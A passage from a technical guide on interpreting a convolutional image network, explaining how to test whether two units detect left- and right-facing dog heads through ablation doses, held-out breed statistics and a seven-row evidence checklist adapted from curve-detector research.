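| Its response to the mirrored photograph | −3.0 | +3.0 |

Setting unit A to its mean over dog photographs adds false evidence that right-facing dogs face left. Accuracy could then fall in both columns, and the interaction could shrink even if the network used unit A only for left-facing dogs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly treats zero and the mean as different doses of an intervention in language models.

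Zero and the mean over all photographs are therefore reasonable choices for the two-by-two test, and the result is more convincing if both give the same pattern. The mirrored photograph suits a narrower question because it changes only the direction. Unit A's map from the mirrored photograph must be flipped back to line up with the original dog.

### Chance findings

Ablating two units and checking 118 breeds gives 236 results, and some will look large by chance. Suppose removing unit A makes 5% of predictions wrong and corrects another 5%, at random across breeds. With 50 photographs per breed, the change in a breed's accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10/50}$, or 4.5 points. The worst of the 118 breeds will then typically seem to lose about 11 points, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that unit A is important for that breed.

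Choosing the breeds on some photographs and measuring the damage on others prevents this, as in the experiments by Bau and colleagues and by Prince and colleagues. Traits are likewise chosen on the search half and tested on the test half, using the same split as for the disagreement images. If the final test includes 20 candidate traits, testing each at a significance level of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%.

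As with the correlations, computing the interaction for other pairs of dog units in the layer shows whether 25 points is unusual.

### A checklist for a claim about two units

Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, and they suggest using the same methods for other features. The table adapts these methods to the claim that unit A detects left-facing heads and unit B detects right-facing heads.

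| Evidence for curve detectors | Version for A and B | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images contain curves | Images optimised for A − B and B − A show heads facing opposite ways | Both directions appear in both sets |
| Photographs that activate the units contain curves | Direction predicts which unit responds more on held-out disagreement images | Breed or background predicts it better |
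| Units respond as expected to drawn curves | Rendered heads produce the predicted tuning curves | Both units have the same curve |
| Rotating a photograph shifts the response to the next unit in the family | Mirroring a photograph exchanges the responses of A and B | One unit responds to both versions |
| The input weights form a curve-detecting algorithm | The weight differences come from directional inputs, and editing them removes the preference | The preference survives the edit |
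| Later units use the curves to build circles and spirals | Output weights differ, and the two-by-two test shows an interaction | Both ablations damage the same images |
| Weights set by hand reproduce the detectors | Changing only the named weights turns a copy of A into a unit that responds like B | The edited copy and B still disagree |

To make curve detectors by hand, Olah and colleagues wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. Testing the difference between a pair of detectors takes much less work because it starts with a copy of unit A. If the edited copy correlates at 0.95 with unit B on new dog photographs, the named weights explain most of the difference on those photographs. The baseline is the correlation between the original units, since a pair that already correlates at 0.9 leaves little room for improvement.

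Some rows are harder to complete than others for dog units. Olah and colleagues found that rendering and similar methods take much more effort for complex features, while the arguments based on weights remain practical. They also acknowledge that all seven arguments together don't rule out a rare second cause of a curve detector's response. For units A and B, the photographs in the second row should therefore include cars and other objects as well as dogs.
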